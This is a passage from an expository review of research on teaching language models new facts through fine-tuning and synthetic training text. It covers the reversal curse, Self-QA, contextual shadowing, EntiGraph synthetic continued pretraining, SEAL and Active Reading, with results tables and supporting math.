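The reversal curse was also weaker for the hierarchy. Plain fine-tuning produced some correct reversals there, more than chance would give, but almost none for the celebrities. The team suggests that the hierarchy's network of related facts, which the celebrities lack, provides another route to the answer. Suppose the training text contains "birds include eagles" and the test asks what eagles are. If other documents mention that eagles have wings and that various birds have wings, the model can connect eagles with birds without reversing the original sentence.

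*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same authors, tested this explanation by training models from scratch, so that everything the models knew came from the experiment. The training data described 1,000 entities using 20 relations, each with a reverse form. It contained 20,000 statements in the forward direction and all but 200 of their reversals. One training sequence in eight showed a relation and its reversal together.

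The model recalled the forward facts and could reverse a relation given in its prompt, but it scored near zero on the 200 reversals missing from its training data, even though that data included the other 99%. The failure is therefore not specific to fine-tuning, and a lack of reversed examples does not explain it.

The same researchers then built two versions of a larger hierarchy, with 1,100 entities, 11,000 documents and 64 options per question. In the first version, the model could use general associations to find the answer. For example, if the options for what an eagle is include "bird" and "furniture", a vague association between eagles and wings is enough to pick "bird". In the second version, the test facts and the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy, so they had similar associations. The model did fairly well on reversals in the first version and worse in the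 second.

This supports the explanation by association, though closely matched options make a test harder for any learner. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a model with relevant training documents in its prompt, and its accuracy fell too. But its advantage over the ordinary model was clearer when the associations were weaker, which suggests that the ordinary model had relied more on those associations.

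Association can also lead to false conclusions. A model that has learned that birds generally fly may predict that a particular flightless bird does too. A model may therefore score above chance on reversals in a rich dataset by guessing well based on similar things, without having learned the specific relation.

### Learning a procedure

The original team also tried a small experiment on procedures. They invented an operation called the "derivatoid", which resembles taking a derivative but follows different rules. It turns bˣ into xᵇ and sin x into "meep x". For a product, the rule is to swap the two factors and add the product of their derivatoids. The derivatoid of 35ˣ · sin x is therefore

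sin x · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep x.

When there were only a few examples, the model did better with them in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The researchers augmented the training data by using a program to add a remark before each answer that named the types of function involved, such as an exponential multiplied by a trigonometric function. The remarks improved the results of fine-tuning on eight examples, with a smaller improvement on four.

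The remarks did not give the same benefit when they came after the answer. This suggests that they helped mainly because the trained model wrote a similar remark before answering, which is closer to reasoning step by step than to storing a consequence in the weights. Remarks written by a language model did not help, although the team had not refined the prompt for them. These results are preliminary and give little reason to expect that the gains on facts extend to skills.

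### One family of models

The original study used only Gemini 1.5 Flash and its smaller version, Flash-8B. Augmented fine-tuning did better than plain fine-tuning with both. But Flash-8B was worse at using its prompt, and on some tests, including syllogisms, it did worse with the dataset in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning. So the advantage of putting the dataset in the prompt depends on the model, even within one family.

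The researchers argue that their results should extend to other models, because others had already found the same contrast on reversals in several models. That is reasonable for reversals but less certain for syllogisms and held-out categories, where there are fewer earlier results to support it.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* gives another reason for caution, because it shows that putting examples in the prompt has no general advantage over fine-tuning. It tests models on artificial languages defined by formal rules, and a model succeeds when it assigns a higher probability to a valid string than to an invalid one. Fine-tuning did better than examples in the prompt on strings like those in training, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. Results varied substantially between models with examples in the prompt, but not with fine-tuning.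 These findings do not contradict the results on reversals, since judging strings is a different task from drawing conclusions.

The original study also left out models that reason at length before they answer. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reason before answering questions about facts it has learned. The tests include strict reversals, in which the model cannot use another related fact to find the answer.

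In his lecture, Lampinen reported that learning to reason in this way on one dataset helped with another, which augmentation did not do. It helped more with syllogisms than with reversals. In a reversal such as finding who directed a film, a model that can recall facts only from the director's name has to go through the names it knows until one fits. The model did this well enough to beat chance on a small test set, but this would be impractical with a large number of facts.

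## Learning from news through questions the model writes for itself

The Google DeepMind team mixed rephrasings and inferences in its training text, so its results do not show which of the two helped more. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, trained models on each kind separately. They also tried a third kind, in which a model writes questions about a new fact and then answers them. They call the general approach System-2 Fine-tuning, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. The version with questions is called Self-QA.

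### Seventy-five invented news items

The dataset has 15 short news items in each of five domains: mathematics, coding, discoveries, leaderboards (records in sport, geography and similar fields) and events. Each item comes with five multiple-choice questions, for a total of 375. One mathematics item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. A question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) · 4 = 28. The wrong options include the sum, 7, and the product, 12, which a model guessing from the name might choose.

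Some questions don't mention the news needed to answer them. In one item, the news is that Puerto Rico becomes a US state, and the question is which states have two-word names without "New", "North", "South" or "West". The correct answer is Rhode Island and Puerto Rico. Most items describe plausible events, unlike the MQuAKE example in which James Watt created *WALL-E*. Park and colleagues wrote nearly all of the items by hand because OpenAI's o1 and o3 models produced vague news and questions that revealed their answers.

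The models write out their reasoning before choosing an option, so a model that recalls the definition of addiplication can do the arithmetic step by step. Each model answers every question five times with the options in random order.

### Paraphrases, implications and questions

In all three methods, the model has the news in its prompt while it writes the training text. The finished training examples leave the news out of the prompt. For addiplication, they might look like this:

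| Method | Request in the training example | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Tell me more about addiplication | The news item itself |
| Paraphrase | Tell me more about addiplication | To addiplicate two numbers, multiply their sum by the second |
| Implication | Tell me more about addiplication | A paragraph on what the new operation could lead to |
| Self-QA | What is the addiplication of 2 and 5? | The sum is 7, and 7 · 5 = 35 |

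Self-QA uses two conversations. In one, the model writes ten questions in a row and is asked each time to cover a different aspect of the news. In the other, the model has the news in its prompt and answers a question, writing its reasoning as if it had known the news all along.

Park and colleagues tested six Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote its own training text and trained on 1,024 conversations per news item. Each training run combined all 15 items in a domain, for a total of 15,360 conversations. The model went through these four times, using LoRA and ordinary next-word training. Unlike context distillation, this method did not train the model to match a teacher's distribution.

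With the news in the prompt, models with 3 billion parameters or more answered most questions correctly. After plain fine-tuning on the news, they answered far fewer correctly. The two smallest models often answered incorrectly even with the news in the prompt, so they were also poor at writing text to learn from.

Self-QA was the best of the three methods across model sizes and domains. In mathematics and coding, it made the larger models almost as accurate as they were with the news in the prompt. In the 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases had little effect, while implications helped considerably but less than questions.

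The generated text suggests why questions worked better than implications. One mathematics item defines an operation called "logdiff" as log(|x − y| + 1). When prompted for implications, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote about possible uses in finance and machine learning but calculated no values. In a Self-QA example, the same model generated a question about what values the operation can take and worked out that they run from zero to infinity, which gives practice in using the definition that the implications did not.

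The results were weaker for discoveries, leaderboards and events. Models sometimes answered from their old knowledge. After training on paraphrases of a story in which an AI system becomes mayor of Helsinki, the 7-billion-parameter model still named Juhana Vartiainen as mayor. But Self-QA did well on coding items, which also conflict with what the models knew because they change how existing software works. Another possible reason is that the mathematics and coding questions usually name the new operation or software version, which helps the model recall the news. A question such as "Are we alone in the universe?" does not point to a particular news item. The pattern also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, Self-QA matched or beat putting the news in the prompt on discoveries and events.

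Two features of the evaluation make small differences hard to interpret. Each domain has only 75 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about six percentage points, even if the questions are independent. Park and colleagues also report the best of 11 checkpoints, chosen by accuracy on the test questions, which makes every method look somewhat better. They found the same overall pattern at the end of training, except that plain fine-tuning then nearly always scored zero. Random guessing would score 25%, so those models had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

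### Is it the question or the variety?

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) got much better results from simple restatements in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They taught Qwen3 models made-up facts, such as that the metal zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that has fully learned this should know that a zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. Under lenient grading, an answer passes if it includes the relevant fact, while strict grading requires the right conclusion. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

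When the training text repeated one statement in two fixed formats, this gap was 27.4 points. It was 5.4 points when the text used 24 varied prompts for recalling or rephrasing the fact, even though none of them showed the fact being applied. Training longer on the single statement did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In *New News*, every paraphrase follows a general request to hear more about the topic, so the model practises only one kind of response. The restatements in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment answer varied prompts. Varied prompts may therefore matter as much as new inferences in the answers.

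A weakness of training on questions, as *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) points out, is that the model learns only from the facts the question writer chooses. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) indicates how large this problem is for context distillation on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The normalised score rose with diminishing returns, from 0.506 with 20 generated questions per passage to 0.601 with 50 and 0.650 with 100. It was 0.988 in an "oracle" condition, which apparently used the test questions themselves.

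Park and colleagues found that the questions their models wrote were very similar in meaning to the test questions, though not identical in wording. With addiplication, the model still has something to learn, because practice on 2 and 5 does not supply the answer for 3 and 4. But a similar question about an event may already contain the tested answer.

### Contextual shadowing

Park and colleagues then put a short exchange stating the news in front of each question and answer, within the same training example. This removed almost all of the learning. It happened with paraphrases, implications and questions, and at every model size. They call it the contextual shadowing effect.

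The explanation comes from the gradient of the training loss. Let zᵢ be the model's raw score for token i, and let pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) be its probability. If the correct next token is y, the loss is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Differentiating with respect to each score gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ,

where tᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. For any weight w in the model, the chain rule then gives

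∂L/∂w = Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ) · ∂zᵢ/∂w,

so the differences pᵢ − tᵢ scale the learning signal for every weight. Training moves against the gradient, which pushes the correct token's score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p_y.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 when the news comes earlier in the example, and 0.05 when it does not.

| | News earlier in the example | Question alone |
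|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Loss | 0.02 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Upward push on its score | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The training signal is more than 45 times as strong without the news in the context, because with the news the model already predicts the answer well and has very little error left to correct.

The size of the gradient is probably not the whole explanation. Park and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients alone need not stop learning. But the same examples also contain the news item, whose words are harder to predict and produce larger gradients, so the model is mostly trained to repeat the news, much as in plain fine-tuning. The smaller gradients from the answer make it more likely given both the news and the question. The model can achieve this by paying closer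 attention to the news, but in the test it must answer from the question alone.

Shadowing probably also weakened Padmanabhan and colleagues' and Akyürek and colleagues' continuations baselines. Context distillation avoids it because only the teacher sees the fact.

### Textbooks and papers as training text

A textbook chapter might define addiplication and then use it in exercises a few pages later. If the whole chapter is one training example, the definition makes the exercises easier to predict, so training does less to store the definition in the model's weights. The definition is still hard to predict where it first appears, so the model may learn to recite it without learning to use it. Park and colleagues raise this concern about scientific papers and textbooks but do not test it.

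Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, provide more direct evidence. They trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of long books, and varied only the context window, which is how much continuous text a model could see at once. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions given without supporting text rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. But the questions covered general science and common sense, so they did not test whether the models had learned what the books said.

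In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came after eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were on the right subject. Training with a larger number of relevant documents made the models better at questions with helpful documents, but worse at questions without any. Prompt length does not explain the difference, because the number of documents was constant.

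With relevant documents in the training examples, the gradients in the feed-forward blocks also became smaller relative to those in the attention layers. Local edits such as ROME change stored facts in the feed-forward blocks, while the attention layers bring in information from earlier text. Models did better without documents when Uzunoglu and colleagues trained only the feed-forward blocks than when they trained only the attention layers. This supports the idea that training with a visible source teaches a model to look things up.

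One remedy is to split a document so that some exercises appear without the definition. But very short windows also did worse in the pretraining experiment, and splitting plain documents sometimes hurt results in the Google DeepMind study. Separate questions avoid the problem without cutting up the original text, provided each answer makes sense without the source.

### The curse of overexposure

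Fine-tuning on news can also make a model worse at using that news when it appears in the prompt. In most of Park and colleagues' training runs, accuracy with the news in the prompt fell at some point, even as accuracy without it rose. They call this the curse of overexposure. It occurred with every fine-tuning method they tested, but longer training often restored the lost accuracy.

Park and colleagues suggest that too much exposure to the news damages the mechanisms a model uses to read its prompt, but they did not identify the cause. It may have little to do with the news itself, since Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that ordinary training on instructions and responses can also weaken a model's use of information in its prompt. A developer who trains a model on new facts and also plans to supply documents in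 the prompt should therefore test both how well the model learned the facts and how well it uses the documents.

After Self-QA, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept their scores on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, except that the larger model's mathematics score fell slightly after it trained on discoveries. This fits the *MixSD* result that training on text in a model's own style causes less forgetting. Models also forgot relatively little of one news domain when they trained on another.

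That test covered only two domains in turn. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 4B twenty facts one after another. It then correctly answered 46% of questions about the first 19 if every fact had been taught through varied examples, and 1% if every fact had been taught as a repeated statement. Another experiment changed the type of training text separately for an early fact and for ten later ones. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the early one by 37.6 points, while using them for the early fact made no clear difference. Repetitive training on later facts therefore seems to cause most of the forgetting.

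### Model size, data quality and compute

Larger models did better with Self-QA, but they also wrote better training text. To separate the effects of student and text, Park and colleagues trained each of the six models on text from every model, using the mathematics and coding items. Success required both a capable enough student and good enough text. Strong models could still learn more from a weak model's text than the weak model did.

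On mathematics, models with 3 billion parameters or more reached similar accuracy after the same amount of fine-tuning compute. Training compute per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a 14-billion-parameter model processes about a fifth as much text as a 3-billion-parameter model for the same compute. If both reach the same accuracy, the larger one has learned more from each example. The two smallest models did not follow this pattern, even with as much compute as the 14-billion-parameter model.

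Park and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence of a scaling law. Each model trained on text it wrote itself, so the larger models may appear more efficient partly because they wrote better questions and answers.

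## Turning a small set of documents into a large synthetic corpus

Park and colleagues taught models news items of a few sentences each. A textbook or a company's internal documents may hold thousands of facts, many of which appear only once. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) teach a model such documents. They first use a language model to expand the documents into a much larger body of text, then continue pretraining the target model on that text.

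Yang and colleagues give the example of a new field of mathematics that exists only in a few textbooks. Models learn linear algebra easily because the web also has lecture notes, forum answers and code about it, which explain and apply the same ideas in many ways. For the new field, a generator has to write this kind of material. Yang and colleagues started from 1.3 million tokens, while earlier projects that adapted models to fields such as medicine or law used about 15 billion or more.

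The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), covers the same work with further experiments and explains the choice of method. Local weight edits change single facts and do not scale to whole documents, while looking documents up at question time keeps the knowledge outside the weights and is limited by the length of the prompt.

### Two prompts

The method, EntiGraph, processes one document at a time.

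1. The generator, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the document, summarises it and lists its entities: the people, places, objects and concepts that matter in it.
2. For each pair of entities, the generator receives the document again along with the two names. It retells the document with a focus on the first entity, retells it with a focus on the second, and then discusses how the two interact.

The generator does the same for some groups of three. The prompt also encourages it to mention the document's title in each part, so that the subject is clear.

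One of the documents is "Cosmic Yo-Yo", a science-fiction story by Ross Rocklynne about two men who deliver asteroids to rich customers. Starre Lowenthal has agreed to marry her fiancé only if he can get one particular asteroid, and she occupies it so that nobody can deliver it. A text about Lowenthal and the asteroid would have to explain the agreement and why she is there, while a text about the two men and their competitors would cover the business rivalry.

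A document with n entities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. With 30 entities, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each pair or triple calls for a different text. Repeated requests to paraphrase the document are identical, so the outputs differ mainly because of random sampling and tend to emphasize the same things.

EntiGraph and paraphrasing differ more in which facts a text brings together than in how far they depart from the source's wording, so wording probably does not explain EntiGraph's advantage. Yang measured the share of short token sequences in the synthetic text that also occur in the source document. For two-token sequences, the share was 23.4% with EntiGraph and 21.4% with paraphrases. For eight-token sequences, it was 0.24% with EntiGraph and 0.51% with paraphrases, so neither method copies much.

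The discussion of how two entities interact comes after two retellings of the document, so the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found may reduce how much the model learns from that discussion.

### Results on 4,609 questions

The documents are 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that ranges from science fiction to journalism. They average about 5,000 tokens each. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to expand them to 455 million tokens, roughly 350 times the original length, then trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two epochs.

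QuALITY also includes 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Many were written for readers who have the article at hand, so the researchers added the article's title and author to each question. The model reasons in writing before it chooses an option.

| Model | Available in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 39.49% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | Question only | 56.22% |
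| GPT-4 | Question only | 51.30% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieved passages | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | Retrieved passages | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 | The whole article | 86.09% |

The researchers also trained on random samples of the synthetic corpus to see how accuracy depends on the amount of text. Accuracy rose roughly log-linearly, with each doubling of the text adding a similar number of percentage points. Going from 200 to 400 million tokens therefore raises accuracy about as much as going from 20 to 40 million, but requires ten times as much additional text.

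Continued pretraining on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse than it was before training. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow sample of English may damage general language ability. They also suggest that the articles state each fact in too few ways for the model to learn it well, but that could explain only a lack of improvement.

For the paraphrase baseline, GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote each article in three styles: words a toddler would understand, Wikipedia-style prose, and terse prose for scholars. Accuracy grew much more slowly than with EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. They did not test whether paraphrases would catch up at 455 million tokens, but the trend made that seem unlikely.

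Question-and-answer pairs were a stronger alternative. Training on 28 million tokens of them raised accuracy steeply, and EntiGraph reached a similar level with more text. But the pairs cost over $5,000 to generate, because GPT-4 has to process a whole article for each short batch of questions. They also prepare the model for one kind of task, while Yang and colleagues wanted it to gain knowledge it could use in other tasks too.

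They tested this by fine-tuning the trained models to follow instructions, then asking them to summarize the articles given only each article's title and author. GPT-4 checked each claim in the summaries against the article. When asked for longer summaries, the EntiGraph model added many important claims and few false ones, while the model trained on the raw articles added mostly false ones. For example, the raw-article model described "Beach Scene", a story by Marshall King, as a painting of people enjoying a day by the sea. The EntiGraph model's summary correctly said that the main character, Purnie, can stop time and meets explorers who want to capture him, but it called Purnie a boy, although he is an animal, and got the ending wrong.

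### Mixing in ordinary text

Training on 455 million tokens about 265 articles could make a model forget other things. To limit this, Yang and colleagues used replay, mixing text similar to the original pretraining data into the new training data. At each training step, the batch had a 10% chance of coming from RedPajama, an open collection of mostly web text, instead of the synthetic corpus.

They did not run the same training without replay, so it is unclear how much replay helped. The model trained on the raw articles also had 10% replay, the best setting they found for it, and still got worse. As a rough check on general ability, they instruction-tuned the EntiGraph model and compared its answers to everyday requests with GPT-4's. The EntiGraph model won 6.25% of the comparisons, close to Llama 2 Chat 13B's 7.7%.

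### Training compared with retrieval

Retrieval is the usual way to give a model access to a set of documents. A search system cuts the documents into passages, finds those most similar to the question and puts them in the prompt. Yang and colleagues built a strong retrieval system that used a second model to rank the passages, and they tuned its settings separately for the trained and untrained Llama.

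Retrieval raised the untrained model's accuracy by 20.86 points, and EntiGraph training raised it by 16.73, or 80% as much. Using both gave 62.60% accuracy, 2.25 points more than retrieval alone. Most of what the model learned in training was probably also in the retrieved passages, since the combined gain might have been far larger if the two methods had supplied entirely separate knowledge.

For 99.63% of questions, the top eight search results included a passage from the right article, though not necessarily the one containing the answer. But GPT-4 answered 86.09% of questions correctly with the whole article in its prompt, which suggests that Llama's remaining errors came partly from weaker reading comprehension and reasoning.

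Retrieval adds text to every request, while training happens once. In this case, training took about 41 hours on eight H100 processors, not counting the work of generating the corpus. Training makes more sense when many questions concern the same documents.

### Whether the knowledge came from GPT-4

GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so it could have added its own knowledge of the articles to the synthetic text. That knowledge can't explain the whole gain, because without the articles, the trained Llama model scored 56.22% and GPT-4 scored 51.30%.

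Yang tested the point more directly by replacing GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model being trained, and found that a strong generator helps but is not required. Llama generated 334 million tokens. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text at every corpus size, but it rose at the same rate per doubling and ended above the score GPT-4 itself got without access to the articles. EntiGraph also did better than paraphrasing when Llama wrote the text for both.

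A generator can also produce connections that the document does not support. Yang and colleagues checked 150 random sentences from the GPT-4 corpus. About half were subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives, and the document supported 94.4% of the rest. That group had only about 70 sentences, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 99%. They expect more errors with harder material, such as research papers.

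Yang also tried the method on 15 lecture transcripts from Coursera, an online course provider, totaling only 124,000 tokens. Training on 32 million synthetic tokens raised accuracy on exam questions in subjects such as data science from 48.26% to 53.87%. This gain was smaller than the one on QuALITY, which has a much larger corpus.

### A model of training as memorisation

Rewriting documents helps even though it adds no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain this with a document that connects A with B in one sentence and B with C in another. A model trained on the document may learn both links without learning how A relates to C. The generator has the whole document in its prompt, so it can work out that relation and write it down.

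They model this mathematically with V entities, where a fact is a link from one entity to another. The source documents contain each possible link with probability p = λ/V, independently of the others, so an entity has about λ outgoing links on average. Training is pure memorisation, so the language model stores every link in its training text and no others. Synthetic text is then added in rounds.

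1. The generator draws two entities x and y at random.
2. It looks for the shortest path from x to y through links in the source documents.
3. If there is one, it writes down a link from x to every entity on the path, including y. If there is none, it writes nothing.

Suppose there are four entities, A, B, C and D, and the source states only A → B and B → C. Training on the source teaches the model two of the 4 × 3 = 12 possible links. When the generator draws A and C, it follows the path through B and writes A → C. The chance of this draw is 1/12 in each round, so the probability that the link has appeared after t rounds is 1 − (11/12)ᵗ, which is 65% after 12 rounds and 96% after 36.

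The model has then learned three of the 12 possible links, and more text cannot add any. D stays unconnected because no path leads to or from it. Links here have a direction, so the generator never writes B → A, and the reversal curse remains. Real EntiGraph text focuses on each entity in turn and probably states many relations in both directions.

For a large number of entities, the share of links that the model eventually knows approaches

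C = (1 − ρ)²,

where ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)).

Here ρ is the probability that a search starting from one entity soon runs out of new entities. This happens only if the search runs out along every outgoing link, which has probability ρᵏ for k links. Averaging over the random number of links gives exp(λ(ρ − 1)). With probability 1 − ρ, the search reaches a large part of the network. By the same argument, a given entity is reachable from a large part of the network with probability 1 − ρ. For a typical pair, a path from the first entity to the second requires both, so its probability is (1 − ρ)².

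| λ | ρ | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, the source contains only 0.2% of all possible links, but generation eventually raises this to about 63%. These are the links that have a path, and they make up the deductive closure of the source in this simple world. The other 37% have no path, like the links to D. If λ is 1 or less, the only solution is ρ = 1, so C is zero and generation adds almost nothing.

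### Why accuracy rises quickly and then slowly

Some links appear sooner than others because more draws produce them. Suppose C in the example also leads to a fifth entity, E. Drawing A and E gives a path through B and C, so the generator writes both A → C and A → E. Two different draws now produce A → C, but only one produces A → E.

Yang and colleagues prove limits on the overall speed. Let N = V(V − 1) be the number of possible links and L = ln V / ln λ the typical length of a shortest path. For large V, the share of links known after t rounds lies, up to a small error, between

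p + C(1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵗ) and p + C(1 − (1 − L/N)ᵗ).

The lower limit counts only draws of exactly the right pair, while the upper limit also allows for the other links the generator writes along each path. With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, L is about 10.

Between these limits, the curve is a sum of exponentials with different speeds. It rises fast at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off. The researchers fitted a curve of this kind to the QuALITY results, with x as the amount of synthetic text in millions of tokens:

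accuracy = 64.5 − 13.8 × 0.9989ˣ − 8.5 × 0.8961ˣ − 3.9 × 0.0546ˣ.

The last term almost disappears within the first million tokens, and the one before it halves about every 6 million tokens. The first exponential term halves only every 630 million tokens, so by 455 million tokens it accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap between accuracy and its 64.5% ceiling. If the curve held for larger corpora, doubling the corpus would raise accuracy from 56% to about 59.5%.

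The close fit is only weak evidence for the mathematical model, because the curve has seven adjustable numbers and could follow many series that rise and flatten. The middle phase need not be logarithmic, since the proof works equally well for other functions with that general shape. But the prediction that accuracy levels off is plausible. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested other models on the same questions and found that accuracy from training on EntiGraph text levelled off below that of retrieval.

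### What the trained model has to infer

In the mathematical model, the generator makes all the inferences before the language model is trained, as in the Google DeepMind team's augmented fine-tuning.

The main experiment is compatible with this but does not test it. The corpus contains about 1.7 million synthetic tokens for each 5,000-token article, so it probably states the answers to many of the test questions, perhaps several times. Yang and colleagues do not report its coverage, the share of tested answers that the training text contains. The rise to 56.22% therefore shows that the model learned the articles, but not how much it inferred.

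One example suggests that the model can do more than repeat stated links. EntiGraph works from one document at a time, so no synthetic text discussed two articles together. The collection includes two articles by the journalist David Plotz, one on American dentistry and one on the film *Fight Club*. When asked to compare their styles, the trained model called the first critical and investigative and the second satirical and humorous.

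This evidence is informal, and Yang and colleagues call the request artificial. The model described one article and then the other, so it could have recalled the two descriptions separately, without a stored link between the articles. It is also easier to write a plausible comparison of style than to answer a question that has only one right answer.

The mathematical model treats all the documents as one network, but EntiGraph can only follow paths within each document. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a conclusion that EntiGraph would therefore miss. In one document, a company has good results but its unpaid customer bills have grown by 35%. According to another, growth above 30% signals a risk of bad debt. A generator needs both documents to conclude that the company is at risk.

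Jiang and colleagues' method connects passages from different documents that mention related entities, and *WRAP++* (2026) does something similar with linked Wikipedia articles. Jiang and colleagues report that their method outperforms the previous best method on questions that require several documents and performs similarly on ordinary reading comprehension. We would expect this pattern if models mostly learn the connections that their training text states explicitly.

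## Which way of generating text works best

EntiGraph uses a form of synthetic text chosen in advance, discussions of pairs and triples of entities. Other methods use reinforcement learning to train a generator to write text that raises the test score of the model trained on it. The generator can also plan its own approach to each document, or researchers can write a few good prompts and use them for every document.

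### Rewarding text that teaches well

*Self-Adapting Language Models* describes SEAL, a method from MIT in which a model practises writing its own training text. The material is SQuAD's short Wikipedia passages, each with about five questions whose answers are stretches of the passage. Qwen 2.5 7B goes through this loop:

1. With a passage in its prompt, the model writes a list of implications, as in DCT.
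2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on the list, using LoRA.
3. The copy answers the questions without the passage. Its accuracy is the list's score.
4. They do this for five lists per passage and keep the list with the highest score.
5. After 50 passages, they set the copies aside and fine-tune the original model to write the 50 winning lists.

A second round then starts from the improved writer. For N passages cᵢ with M lists sᵢⱼ each, the gradient that increases the expected reward is approximately

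(1/NM) · Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ ln p_θ(sᵢⱼ | cᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ is 1 for a winning list and 0 for any other. The zero terms drop out, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. The formula treats the reward as a constant because nobody can differentiate through a whole fine-tuning run and a test. The researchers also tried more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms but found them unstable.

The method takes a lot of compute. Each round scores 250 lists three times with different random seeds, which takes 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two H100 processors. The method also needs questions and answers for every passage used to train the writer.

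The table gives accuracy on new passages, either learned one at a time or 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Two rounds of reinforcement learning made a small model's text at least as useful as GPT-4.1's, but changing the prompt helped more. With one passage and no reinforcement learning, asking for a long list of implications gave 49.3%, and asking for several rewrites of the passage gave 49.4%. The two rounds then added between 2.5 and 11.4 points, depending on the prompt, and the best result was 55.6%, with rewrites. In the example the researchers show, reinforcement learning made the list of implications much longer and more detailed,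 so some of SEAL's original gain may have come from writing more.

### Study strategies for each document

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Meta, that lets the generator choose the format. The generator first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as a timeline for a historical period, an analogy or a quiz. It then receives the document again with one strategy at a time and applies that strategy. In a second version, the generator is also told what kind of test is coming, such as a trivia competition, and generates some possible questions before choosing its strategies.

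Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words generated by each method. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench has questions about companies' financial filings.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, stated facts | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
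| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test known | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| Document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

Generating more paraphrases stopped helping early, and generating more questions and answers stopped helping somewhat later, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. On the full FinanceBench set, which includes numerical and logical reasoning, general Active Reading reached only 60% of the score achieved with the document in the prompt, compared with 78% on stated facts.

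Lin and colleagues also measured coverage, which few studies in this field do. For 100 SimpleWikiQA questions, a larger Llama model judged whether the generated text contained the answer. Generated question-answer pairs had the highest coverage, but with every method, most answers appeared within the first 75 generated texts per document. So Active Reading led on these questions mainly because models trained on its text better learned facts that all the training sets contained. Lin and colleagues think this is because its text was more varied.

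Generating the training text with a larger model did not help. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model also learned more from its own text.

When Lin and colleagues added text covering 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. A higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored it. They then generated a trillion tokens covering 6 million articles and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them, mixed in equal parts with pretraining text. The model's score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

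### Seven fixed prompts

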